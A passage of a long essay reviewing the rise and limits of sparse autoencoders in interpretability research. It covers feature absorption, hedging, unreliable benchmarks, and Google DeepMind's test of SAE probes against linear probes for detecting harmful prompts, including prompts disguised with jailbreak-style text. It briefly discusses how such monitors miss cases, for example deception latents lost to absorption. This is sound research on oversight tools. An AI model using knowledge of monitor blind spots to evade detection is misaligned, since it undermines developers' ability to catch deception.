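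The method is older than the superposition story. Lamsiyah and colleagues trace a precedent to 2018, when Trifonov and colleagues learned sparse, interpretable representations of sentences. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a "lovely 2021 paper" that used the same idea, with Yann LeCun as senior author, and regretted that Facebook's AI lab had not continued the work. These two papers are about the closest the history comes to a control case, because researchers had the method without the story and few others took it up. But a lot else changed between 2021 and 2024, including the number of people working on interpretability and the quality of language models.

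The superposition story alone did not make SAEs popular either. Researchers knew it from September 2022, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge soon showed that an SAE could recover known features from artificial data. But SAEs became popular only about a year later, after the results on language models. Some of the delay may just be the time the work took. Still, the order of events is consistent with the story leading a few people to the method and their results attracting other researchers.

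Even without superposition, researchers would have a reason to want something like an SAE. Garriga-Alonso points out that Olah's team had moved from image models to transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer's layers communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and no position in the list has a special role. We could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. Researchers who study the residual stream therefore need some way of choosing directions, even if it holds no more features than it has dimensions. If there is superposition, they also need more directions than dimensions. This explains some of the later work better than it explains the first Anthropic paper, which studied a layer where individual neurons do have a special role.

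### What people saw in 2023

Many researchers may have taken up sparse autoencoders simply because the results impressed them. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron did the same job, and the one whose activity matched the latent most closely responded to a mixture of other languages.

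The team then trained a second language model from a different random starting point and trained an SAE on it. That SAE also had a latent for Arabic script, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first latent's. This makes it unlikely that the first latent was an accident of one training run.

Bricken and colleagues said they had picked these examples because they were easy to check. It is easy to write a rule that recognises Arabic characters, but much harder to write one for text about fantasy games, which another latent seemed to track. They argued separately that the typical latent was interpretable too. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the method deserved a lot more work, especially since a second group had similar results at about the same time. Even Nanda, who knew the field well, said he would not have expected the Base64 latents.

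This explanation is hard to separate from the superposition story. In a comment under his essay, Smith recalled that many people were already excited about the toy-model paper when SAEs began "magically" finding interpretable features. He thought this had looked a bit like validation of the paper's idea of linear features, and that this explained some of the excitement. This is one insider's recollection. Smith called the sequence great science, because a theory had implied that a method would work and then it did.

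The results were good evidence that some features are directions, since changing a direction changed the model's output in the expected way. They were much weaker evidence that a bigger SAE would eventually give a complete account of a model. Text falls into obvious groups, such as languages and file formats, and a method that sorts activations into sparse groups might find many of these whether or not the model consists entirely of features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

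Some researchers hoped SAEs would provide more than a few interesting leads. Nanda's team wrote in December 2025 that it had taken up SAEs because they might give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability work far easier. Anthropic went from closely studying 4,096 latents to training an SAE with 34 million in well under a year, which makes more sense if it hoped to catalogue a model than if it wanted only a few leads. These are the clearest signs that the superposition story influenced what researchers did with SAEs after the first results, although Nanda's team described its motives in retrospect.

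### Demonstrations and admired people

Nanda also gave 80,000 Hours a less flattering explanation. He called mechanistic interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that a certain kind of person cannot leave it alone, and said he was caught by it too. He contrasted it with other kinds of AI safety research, whose researchers he thought were bad at marketing. This may help explain why people entered the field, but not why they worked on SAEs once they were in it.

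Demonstrations come closer to explaining why so many researchers took up sparse autoencoders. Golden Gate Claude was funny and anyone could try it, and it seemed to show that Anthropic could find a concept inside a model and turn it up. Nanda pointed out that people who saw it had no way of knowing whether a Statue of Liberty Claude would have worked as well. Few of the enthusiasts he met had asked whether ordinary instructions could make the chatbot behave the same way, though he thought they probably couldn't quite do it. Golden Gate Claude appeared in May 2024, after the craze had begun, so it can only have added to existing enthusiasm.

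Caveats also tend to get lost between a paper and its audience. Nanda assumes that 95% of people who see a Twitter thread never read past the first post, which has room for 280 characters. The 95% figure is a guess, but someone who saw only the Arabic latent and a link to the 2023 paper would have missed the paper's caveats that the examples were hand-picked and that the team had found no satisfactory measure of success.

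Other critics blamed the papers themselves. *EIS XIII* (2024), a post about Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, accuses the company of overselling. For example, it considers the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" far more general than the experiments could support. It also complains that Anthropic left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a component looks meaningful on one set of texts but turns out not to be. The quoted sentence does seem too general, since it does not specify how many of the features are interpretable or how much of the model they cover.

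If demonstrations and publicity drove the shift, that counts against the second premise, because they would have attracted researchers even without the superposition story. For example, people could enjoy a chatbot that described itself as a bridge without knowing any theory about nearly perpendicular directions.

Hendrycks blames deference to Olah. Replying to the DeepMind team's announcement in December 2025, Hendrycks urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture" and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. This was not hindsight, because Hendrycks had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety over the same doubts. But Hendrycks was commenting on mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and did not identify anyone who took up SAEs because Olah favoured them.

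Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he mentored. Garriga-Alonso still defends SAEs, so this is hard to dismiss as a critic's complaint. But he also says he did not follow the hype at its peak, which makes him a weaker witness to what caused it.

A newcomer who cannot yet judge research directions can reasonably defer to someone with Olah's record. Olah's earlier work had found neurons in image models that detect curves, and Nanda says this line of research convinced him that people might understand neural networks at all. Deference becomes a problem when many newcomers trust the same few people, because fifty researchers who all took one person's advice provide no more evidence for it than one does.

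### A score, free tools and mentors

SAE research also gave researchers a number to improve, which is unusual in interpretability. A researcher can train several SAEs and plot each one's reconstruction error against the average number of latents it uses per token. A new design is better by this measure if it has a lower error for the same number of active latents. Anthropic's April 2024 update observed that once researchers settle on a loss to minimise, dictionary learning becomes a standard machine-learning problem. Many people know how to work on such problems, including people with no particular view on superposition.

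The scores used to judge SAEs were never a very good guide to what researchers wanted. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of success, but one candidate, based on the total information in the SAE and its output, did not track how interpretable the latents were. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who introduced the SAEBench tests, wrote that most earlier work had judged progress by proxy measures whose practical relevance was unclear. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a figure such as "90% of the performance was preserved" means very little, since nobody knows what percentage is enough to catch deception. His team later wrote that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

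The chance to improve a score can explain only part of the shift, because it explains work on SAE design much better than it explains other SAE research. Going by the main topics that Lamsiyah and colleagues assigned, 28 of their 138 studies, or about a fifth, are mainly about designing better SAEs. The rest apply SAEs to areas such as reasoning, safety and speech, or study how to interpret and test the latents.

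Ease of entry is a more complicated explanation. Nanda said that people can get into mechanistic interpretability without much computing power, but in the same interview he described SAEs as quite expensive to train. The Gemma Scope paper also contrasts SAEs with steering and probing, which need little compute, and gives the cost of training SAEs as the reason for the release. Researchers could train SAEs cheaply on very small language models, but for anything larger most of them needed a company to pay for the training first. Gemma Scope sharply lowered the cost of working with SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, let people try them in a browser. Gemma Scope probably helped the craze last and spread, but it appeared at the end of July 2024, too late to have started it.

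Mentors were involved in SAE research from the beginning. Cunningham's 2023 paper was a MATS project supervised by Sharkey. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, a list of Nanda's publications, includes a 2024 paper on a new SAE design with Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, and another on evaluating SAEs with Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange. It also includes work on neurons and steering, so his collaborators did not all work on SAEs. A student who joins a mentor's project has often not compared the alternatives. The choice of SAEs then depends on the mentor's reasons, and one mentor who finds the superposition story convincing can lead to a dozen papers by people who never thought much about it.

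### A bandwagon, or many people reading the same evidence?

A bandwagon forms when people join because others have, and would not have joined otherwise. If two hundred researchers each started work on SAEs because they had read the 2023 papers and judged them promising, the field would look just as crowded, but those researchers would not have joined a bandwagon.

Researchers can all take up a bad method even if each of them reasons sensibly. Suppose they decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not their hints. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two researchers both join, their choices make the odds 2.5 to 1 that the method is good. A negative hint would only halve those odds, to 1.25 to 1, so the third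 researcher joins whatever their own hint is. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their hints don't affect their choices either. If the method is bad, the first two researchers will still both join two times out of nine, and everyone else will follow. If a hundred researchers pooled their hints instead, they would almost never be wrong.

Interpretability researchers had more information than this, since they could read papers and try the latents for themselves. But the example suggests how to tell whether they were following each other. If they were responding to evidence, new projects should have surged after important results and then levelled off, but if they were following each other, new projects should have kept accelerating even without new important results. Checking this would require knowing when projects began, because papers appear months or years later.

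Researchers seem to have followed a prominent team out of SAEs, as they may have followed others into them. By Garriga-Alonso's account, reasons for doubt had been accumulating, and Sharkey's group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, but the turning point seemed to be the DeepMind team's announcement that it was lowering their priority. But the announcement also contained new experiments, so it could have changed minds through its evidence or through the team's prominence. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help the field shift, and that people often misread it as saying SAEs don't work. He evidently expected both the tone and the data to influence people, and the misreadings suggest that the tone did.

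To isolate the effect of the superposition story, someone would have to compare researchers who knew the toy-model paper with others who saw the same latents without knowing it, or examine the reasons people gave at the time for choosing their projects. Nobody seems to have done either. The second premise is therefore well supported for the people who developed SAEs for language models, but only plausible for the much larger number who followed them. Better evidence may exist, because MATS scholars had to submit written research plans in the winter of 2023–24, just as SAEs were becoming popular.

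## Whether sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses

The third premise of the charge is that SAEs delivered less than researchers had hoped. They had hoped, in part, that latents would match the concepts the language model uses, but a latent can be easy to interpret without matching one. For example, a latent that responds to medical text may match a single feature in the model, or the SAE may have combined the model's separate features for diseases, drugs and hospitals. The passages that activate the latent would look much the same in both cases.

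*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strongest version of the hope that sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts requires a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic (no latent is a combination of simpler ones). Someone looking only for leads to investigate could do without all three properties, as long as many of the latents correspond to something real.

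### Why a good reconstruction proves little

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the latents against, so researchers rely on substitute measures, most often how accurately a handful of latents can reconstruct an activation. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the latents match the model's true features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this inference on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. In the more realistic version of the test, the rarest features occurred in about three of every million data points and the most common in about six of every hundred. All four SAEs had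 the same reconstruction score, capturing 71% of the variation in the data, but they recovered very different shares of the features. Three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 43%.

An easier version, in which all the features were equally common, produced an even bigger gap. The fourth SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. One of the others had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200, where "close" means a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

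The test is hard in that it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that the same team trained on Gemma 2 2B had at most one active latent for every seven dimensions. But it is made easier by having features that occur independently, which real features do not.

Reconstruction scores can even mislead about how much of an activation the SAE has captured. In many language models, a few activations are enormous on certain tokens, and as a result a single direction accounts for most of the variation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this inflates the score. SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all their error lies elsewhere. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variation, then

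unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

For their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989, so the true figure is about 890 times the reported one. These SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variation but miss 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. The true and reported figures differ by only a few per cent in Gemma Scope, the SAE collection used in many of the experiments described below.

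### The elephant that does not start with E

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have latents that don't mean what they seem to mean. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent that activates on every token starting with E except "Elephant".

Suppose the model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with E" and one for elephants. The activation on "eagle" is the first direction (ignoring everything else the model represents about eagles), and the activation on "elephant" is the sum of the two. The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction. On "elephant", both latents are active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

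But another arrangement has a lower penalty. The elephant latent can point halfway between the two directions and rebuild the whole activation by itself, with a strength of √2 and so a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with E" latent must then output 0 on "elephant", or the SAE would count that direction twice. The encoder can do this by subtracting the elephant reading from the E reading, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "elephant" and leaves 1 on "eagle". Both arrangements reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with E" latent fails to fire on "elephant".

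Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only alongside another. They also demonstrated it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When the team changed the data so that one appeared only alongside another, absorption affected only those two.

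They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using spelling because a word's first letter is not in dispute. One Gemma Scope latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", while a latent for "short" did. That latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing its contribution made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if the team had already taken the S component out of the latent's direction.

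Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and their measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place. The SAE still contains the information about the letter, but a researcher who watches only the obvious latent will miss it. This is a nuisance when studying spelling, but if the latent is for deception, the missing cases could be the ones that matter, and the examples that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal them.

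### Nine latents for six features

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of three colours and three shapes. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles, a blue square adds 2λ to the loss when colour and shape have separate latents, but only 1.41λ when each of the nine combinations has its own latent. The SAE with nine latents has the lower loss, but it has no latent for blue. Researchers call this merging of concepts "composition", and wider SAEs are more prone to it because they have room for the combinations.

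The SAE is less clearly wrong here than in the elephant case. An SAE is trained only on activations. If every colour comes with a shape, the nine combinations describe those activations as well as the six features do, and the activations don't show which description the model's later layers rely on. The six features are the right description only if the model uses "blue" in the same way for squares and circles, and testing that requires experiments on the model.

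Leask and colleagues looked for composition by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. The SAEs were trained on the small language model GPT-2 and ranged in size from 768 latents to 98,304. Some of the added latents reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, which means they supplied information it had been missing. Others increased the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form. Some of the latents that increased the error resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

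The team then trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first, to see whether they broke down further. A latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The second SAE was also trained to use few latents at a time, so "scientist" may not be a basic unit either. But the experiment shows that single latents often have recognisable parts. Together with the information missing from the smaller SAEs, this is good evidence that an SAE's list of concepts is neither complete nor made up of basic units, and that it depends on the size the researcher chose for the SAE.

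### Nested sparse autoencoders

One reply is that these are faults of a particular training method. Bart Bussmann, a joint first author of the study of canonical units, soon proposed a remedy with Noa Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing size, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones. Training adds up their reconstruction errors:

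L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, used five values of m from 2,048 to 65,536.

This removes most of the reward for absorption. Suppose "starts with E" is among the first 2,048 latents and the elephant latent comes later. The smallest SAE has to reconstruct "elephant" without the elephant latent, so if its "starts with E" latent is inactive, the reconstruction will lack that direction. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for their nested SAE and 0.49 for the same kind of SAE without nesting, both with 40 active latents per token. On average, the nested SAE represented each first letter with one latent, and the ordinary one used three. However, the nested SAE explained 70% of the variation instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. They concluded that the problems of large SAEs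 come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental.

The result on absorption is impressive, but the remedy makes another problem worse. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. Suppose a general feature is present, and a specific feature that is equally strong and at right angles to it accompanies it a fifth of the time. An SAE with only one latent could represent the general feature exactly and ignore the specific one, with an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the latent's direction to include 0.24 units of the specific feature for every unit of the general one lowers the error to 0.15, but the latent then represents neither feature cleanly. In the paper's experiment with these proportions, the trained latent contained almost exactly this mixture.

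The small SAEs inside a Matryoshka SAE have few latents by design, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues found that rebalancing the nested losses reduced the combined damage from hedging and absorption but eliminated neither. Hedging also affects ordinary SAEs. They added 64 new latents to trained SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents and checked whether the old directions shifted. The shift was much smaller in wide SAEs, but it never disappeared. An SAE designer can therefore reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and sometimes a small increase in one allows a large reduction in the other, but nobody has yet removed both.

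### When recovery is possible in theory

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026) examines whether an SAE could ever recover the true features. It derives an exact formula for the best SAE in a simplified case. That SAE recovers the features if they are extremely sparse, but otherwise it generally fails in one of two ways, called shrinking and vanishing.

In the pentagon from the toy-model experiments, when features A and C occur together, their readings shrink so much that B, which is absent, has the strongest reading. Two features stored in opposite directions cancel out completely when both are present at the same strength. When features are extremely sparse, such collisions are rare enough to ignore.

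The proposed remedy is to weight the reconstruction error, giving full weight to entries of the activation that already respond mainly to one feature and less weight to entries that mix several. In the researchers' experiments on synthetic data, this brought the SAE's features closer to the true ones.

The theorem needs care when applied to language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that it assumes an idealised SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, and most SAEs in use don't share them. It also doesn't specify how sparse a real model's features are. Still, it corrects the assumption, easily drawn from early successes on artificial data, that superposition alone is enough for dictionary learning to work. Recovery also depends on how many latents the SAE keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. The survey describes a synthetic experiment with 128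 features in which the share recovered fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the SAE kept 50 latents per input instead of 20.

### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found a unique set of features, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan report that when Paulo and Belrose tested this on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents had a counterpart in a second run.

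Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less likely than random ones to reappear in another run. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set it to zero. In five models, on average, between 44 and 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

The cause was the same dominant direction that inflates the reconstruction scores. An SAE can rebuild it with one latent that points along it, or with many latents that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. A limit on the number of active latents doesn't favour either solution, so each run ends up with a different set. These latents are only about 1% of the total, but removing any one of them disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so they rank at the top.

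Delisle and Tan fixed this by subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, so much of the instability among the most important latents was an avoidable artefact. But across all latents, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. The two Gemma 2 models they tested hardly had the problem, so it can't explain the disappointing results on Gemma 2. Recurring latents can also be wrong, because training two SAEs with the same loss can produce the same error in both, such as a "starts with E" latent that doesn't activate on "elephant".

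### Random networks

Another way to test whether latents reflect what a model has learned is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each with random weights. They also included a control in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

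They then used automated labelling to describe 100 latents from each SAE and score the descriptions. The descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and much better for both than for the control. Other standard metrics showed a broadly similar pattern.

A random network could plausibly contain interpretable features because its input text already has sparse structure. Any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse vector of feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the features. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that this can also hold when the network has ReLUs, and that random networks may even sharpen the sparse structure.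 They left open whether preserving or sharpening that structure explains their main result.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A later version was titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the scoring method rather than to SAEs. The change seems justified, because the SAE latents did differ between trained and random networks. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The automated score didn't reflect this difference because even a single-token description, such as "the word 'short'", is easy to write and verify.

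But the result still refutes the argument, which many people found persuasive, that a latent with a clear meaning shows that the model learned the concept. The concept may come straight from the text. Stronger evidence has to come from interventions, such as removing a latent and seeing whether the model's predictions change as expected. Heap and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that kind of evidence, because a random network makes no useful predictions.

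### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a second, they froze the encoder's random weights, except for the activation thresholds. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

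The table shows their results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents. The two probing columns show how accurately a classifier detects concepts from one latent or five. The last column shows how well edits change one fact about a thing without changing others, such as placing Paris in Japan while keeping French as its language.

| Version | Variation explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
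|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In automated labelling, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The small gap makes it hard to treat such scores as proof that an SAE found real features. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will track a concept by luck, even if their directions are random.

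The paper's summary that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong, though. The summary compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each measure, and no single random version came close on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

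The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise a latent's similarity to almost any direction useful in training to about 0.6. The latent can't match a true feature exactly, but it can still capture a lot of information about one. The version with a fully random decoder is a better test, and it did much worse on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

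### Benchmarks that a perfect answer can fail

If the usual scores cannot separate good SAEs from poor ones, both praise and criticism based on them are somewhat weaker. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. It checked whether scores changed when only the random seed changed, whether they improved as an SAE trained, and whether they agreed with the ground truth on synthetic data.

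Two tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin gave this test a perfect SAE, built from the known features of a synthetic model, and 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs scored higher. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents that matter most for one category and checks whether classifiers for related categories still work. At its usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with how closely the latents matched the true features. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training went on.

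The best test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5, but even this test separated similar designs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from chance differences between runs. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be excellent even when the features are wrong.

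The audit weakens arguments on both sides. Bussmann and colleagues had cited both of the discredited tests as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, so their case now rests mainly on absorption and probing. The near-ties between trained and random SAEs are also weaker evidence than they seem. On the original one-latent probing test, Chanin estimates that single runs of two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, and the trained SAE and the one with the random decoder differed by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which makes the comparison more precise, but such an insensitive test is a poor way to establish that two methods are equally good.

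### A useful approximation

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs may be useful even if they don't find a model's basic units, and recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task. This is reasonable. A researcher who finds a latent for "starts with S" that misses "short" still learns that the model represents first letters, and can then use labelled words to find where the latent fails. The synthetic results also suggest that SAEs often partly recover features. In Chanin's synthetic model, which includes hierarchies and correlations, the trained SAEs' latents had average cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 with their matched features.

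There is also direct evidence that some latents carry information a model uses. In the experiment on "short", for example, removing the S component from one latent's direction eliminated that latent's effect on the model's spelling. But this kind of evidence covers only the latent tested. It doesn't extend to the thousands of other latents in the same SAE just because they have sensible labels.

The defence is much weaker for enumerative safety. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour needs to know that a concept is absent whenever its latent is inactive, and absorption makes that inference unreliable. A wider SAE captures some of the missing concepts, but with the usual training it can also let narrower latents take over cases from general ones. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce this problem, but an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, where the answers are known, provides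 little assurance about concepts for which nobody has labels.

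## Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes and its change of priorities

An imperfect catalogue of concepts is still useful if it helps people do something better than before. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs do this. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already help with some easier ones. The researchers had good reason to want SAEs to pass, because several of them had built Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

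The Google DeepMind researchers wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means telling whether a user's prompt asks for help doing harm.

### The prediction

The team did not expect the SAE to beat a linear probe on familiar data, but hoped it would do better on unfamiliar data. It reasoned that training examples contain three kinds of pattern: noise, which doesn't recur even in new examples of the same kind; spurious correlations, which hold throughout data of that kind but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. With enough data, a probe learns to ignore the noise. If two probes do equally well on familiar data, any difference in their performance on unfamiliar data must then come from how much they rely on spurious correlations.

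A linear probe has enough weights to fit such correlations easily. On Gemma 2 9B, the model in this study, it has a separate weight for each of 3,584 activations. By a classic result in geometry, a linear classifier can almost always separate points perfectly, whatever their labels, if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. The team had 4,046 training prompts, so a linear probe could probably have fitted them perfectly even with random labels. A probe that can use only a few latents is much less able to fit arbitrary labels.

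The team also assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts. Some would be part of the harm itself, such as danger and violence, and others would be signs of it, such as phrasing typical of attempts to get round a model's safety training. If the SAE had a latent or a small group of latents for each concept, a sparse probe could use only those. It should then work better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

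### The test

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took its activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. Taking the highest reading across all of a prompt's tokens generally worked best, but reading only the marker that ends the user's message was about as good. They suspect the model gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at that marker.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing safety, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources, including a set of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The team also disguised some harmful requests with text designed to get past a model's safety training, and placed some harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The disguises and harmless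 tasks in the out-of-distribution set differed from those in the training set, and where similar disguises varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. A disguised request counted as harmful even if the model complied with it, so the probes had to detect harmful requests rather than refusals.

The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. It compared a linear probe on the activations with probes that used either one latent or between 2 and 50. It chose the latents in two ways, which gave similar results. The first took the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The second trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then retrained it on the latents that remained.

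The choice of SAE could have made the comparison unfair. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but the input was ordinary text formatted as user prompts rather than real conversations. When early results were disappointing, the team worried that these SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones on it. Both sets outperformed the originals and performed similarly to each other, so the team used the finetuned SAEs, which were quicker to produce.

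The team then tried two more ways to improve the SAEs. It reset some latents to random values so that they could learn new concepts, and it added the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data. Neither made a significant difference, although the team suspected that its set-up was too noisy to detect small effects. The result makes it less likely that the SAEs did badly only because they had not been trained on such prompts.

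### The results

The team measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

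The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data. It scored about 0.999 out of distribution, so it put only about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, even though the prompts came from new sources and had new disguises. The team had not expected any method to do so well on what seemed a complicated task.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. The extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap overall, though in some cases the best latent came close to the linear probe out of distribution.

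Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe, and with about 20 they could fit the training data. They were also close to perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on prompts from other sources. The team had predicted the opposite, that using only a few readable latents would make the classifier more robust.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. The table shows how much this reduced performance.

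| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 from an AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in a thousand. The restriction to a few latents can't explain this drop, because these probes could use everything the SAE had rebuilt. The SAE evidently failed to rebuild some of the information that helps a probe handle unfamiliar prompts. The extra training on chat data reduced the drop by only about a fifth. On familiar data the drop is less than a tenth as large, so it is easy to miss there.

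### The question-mark latent

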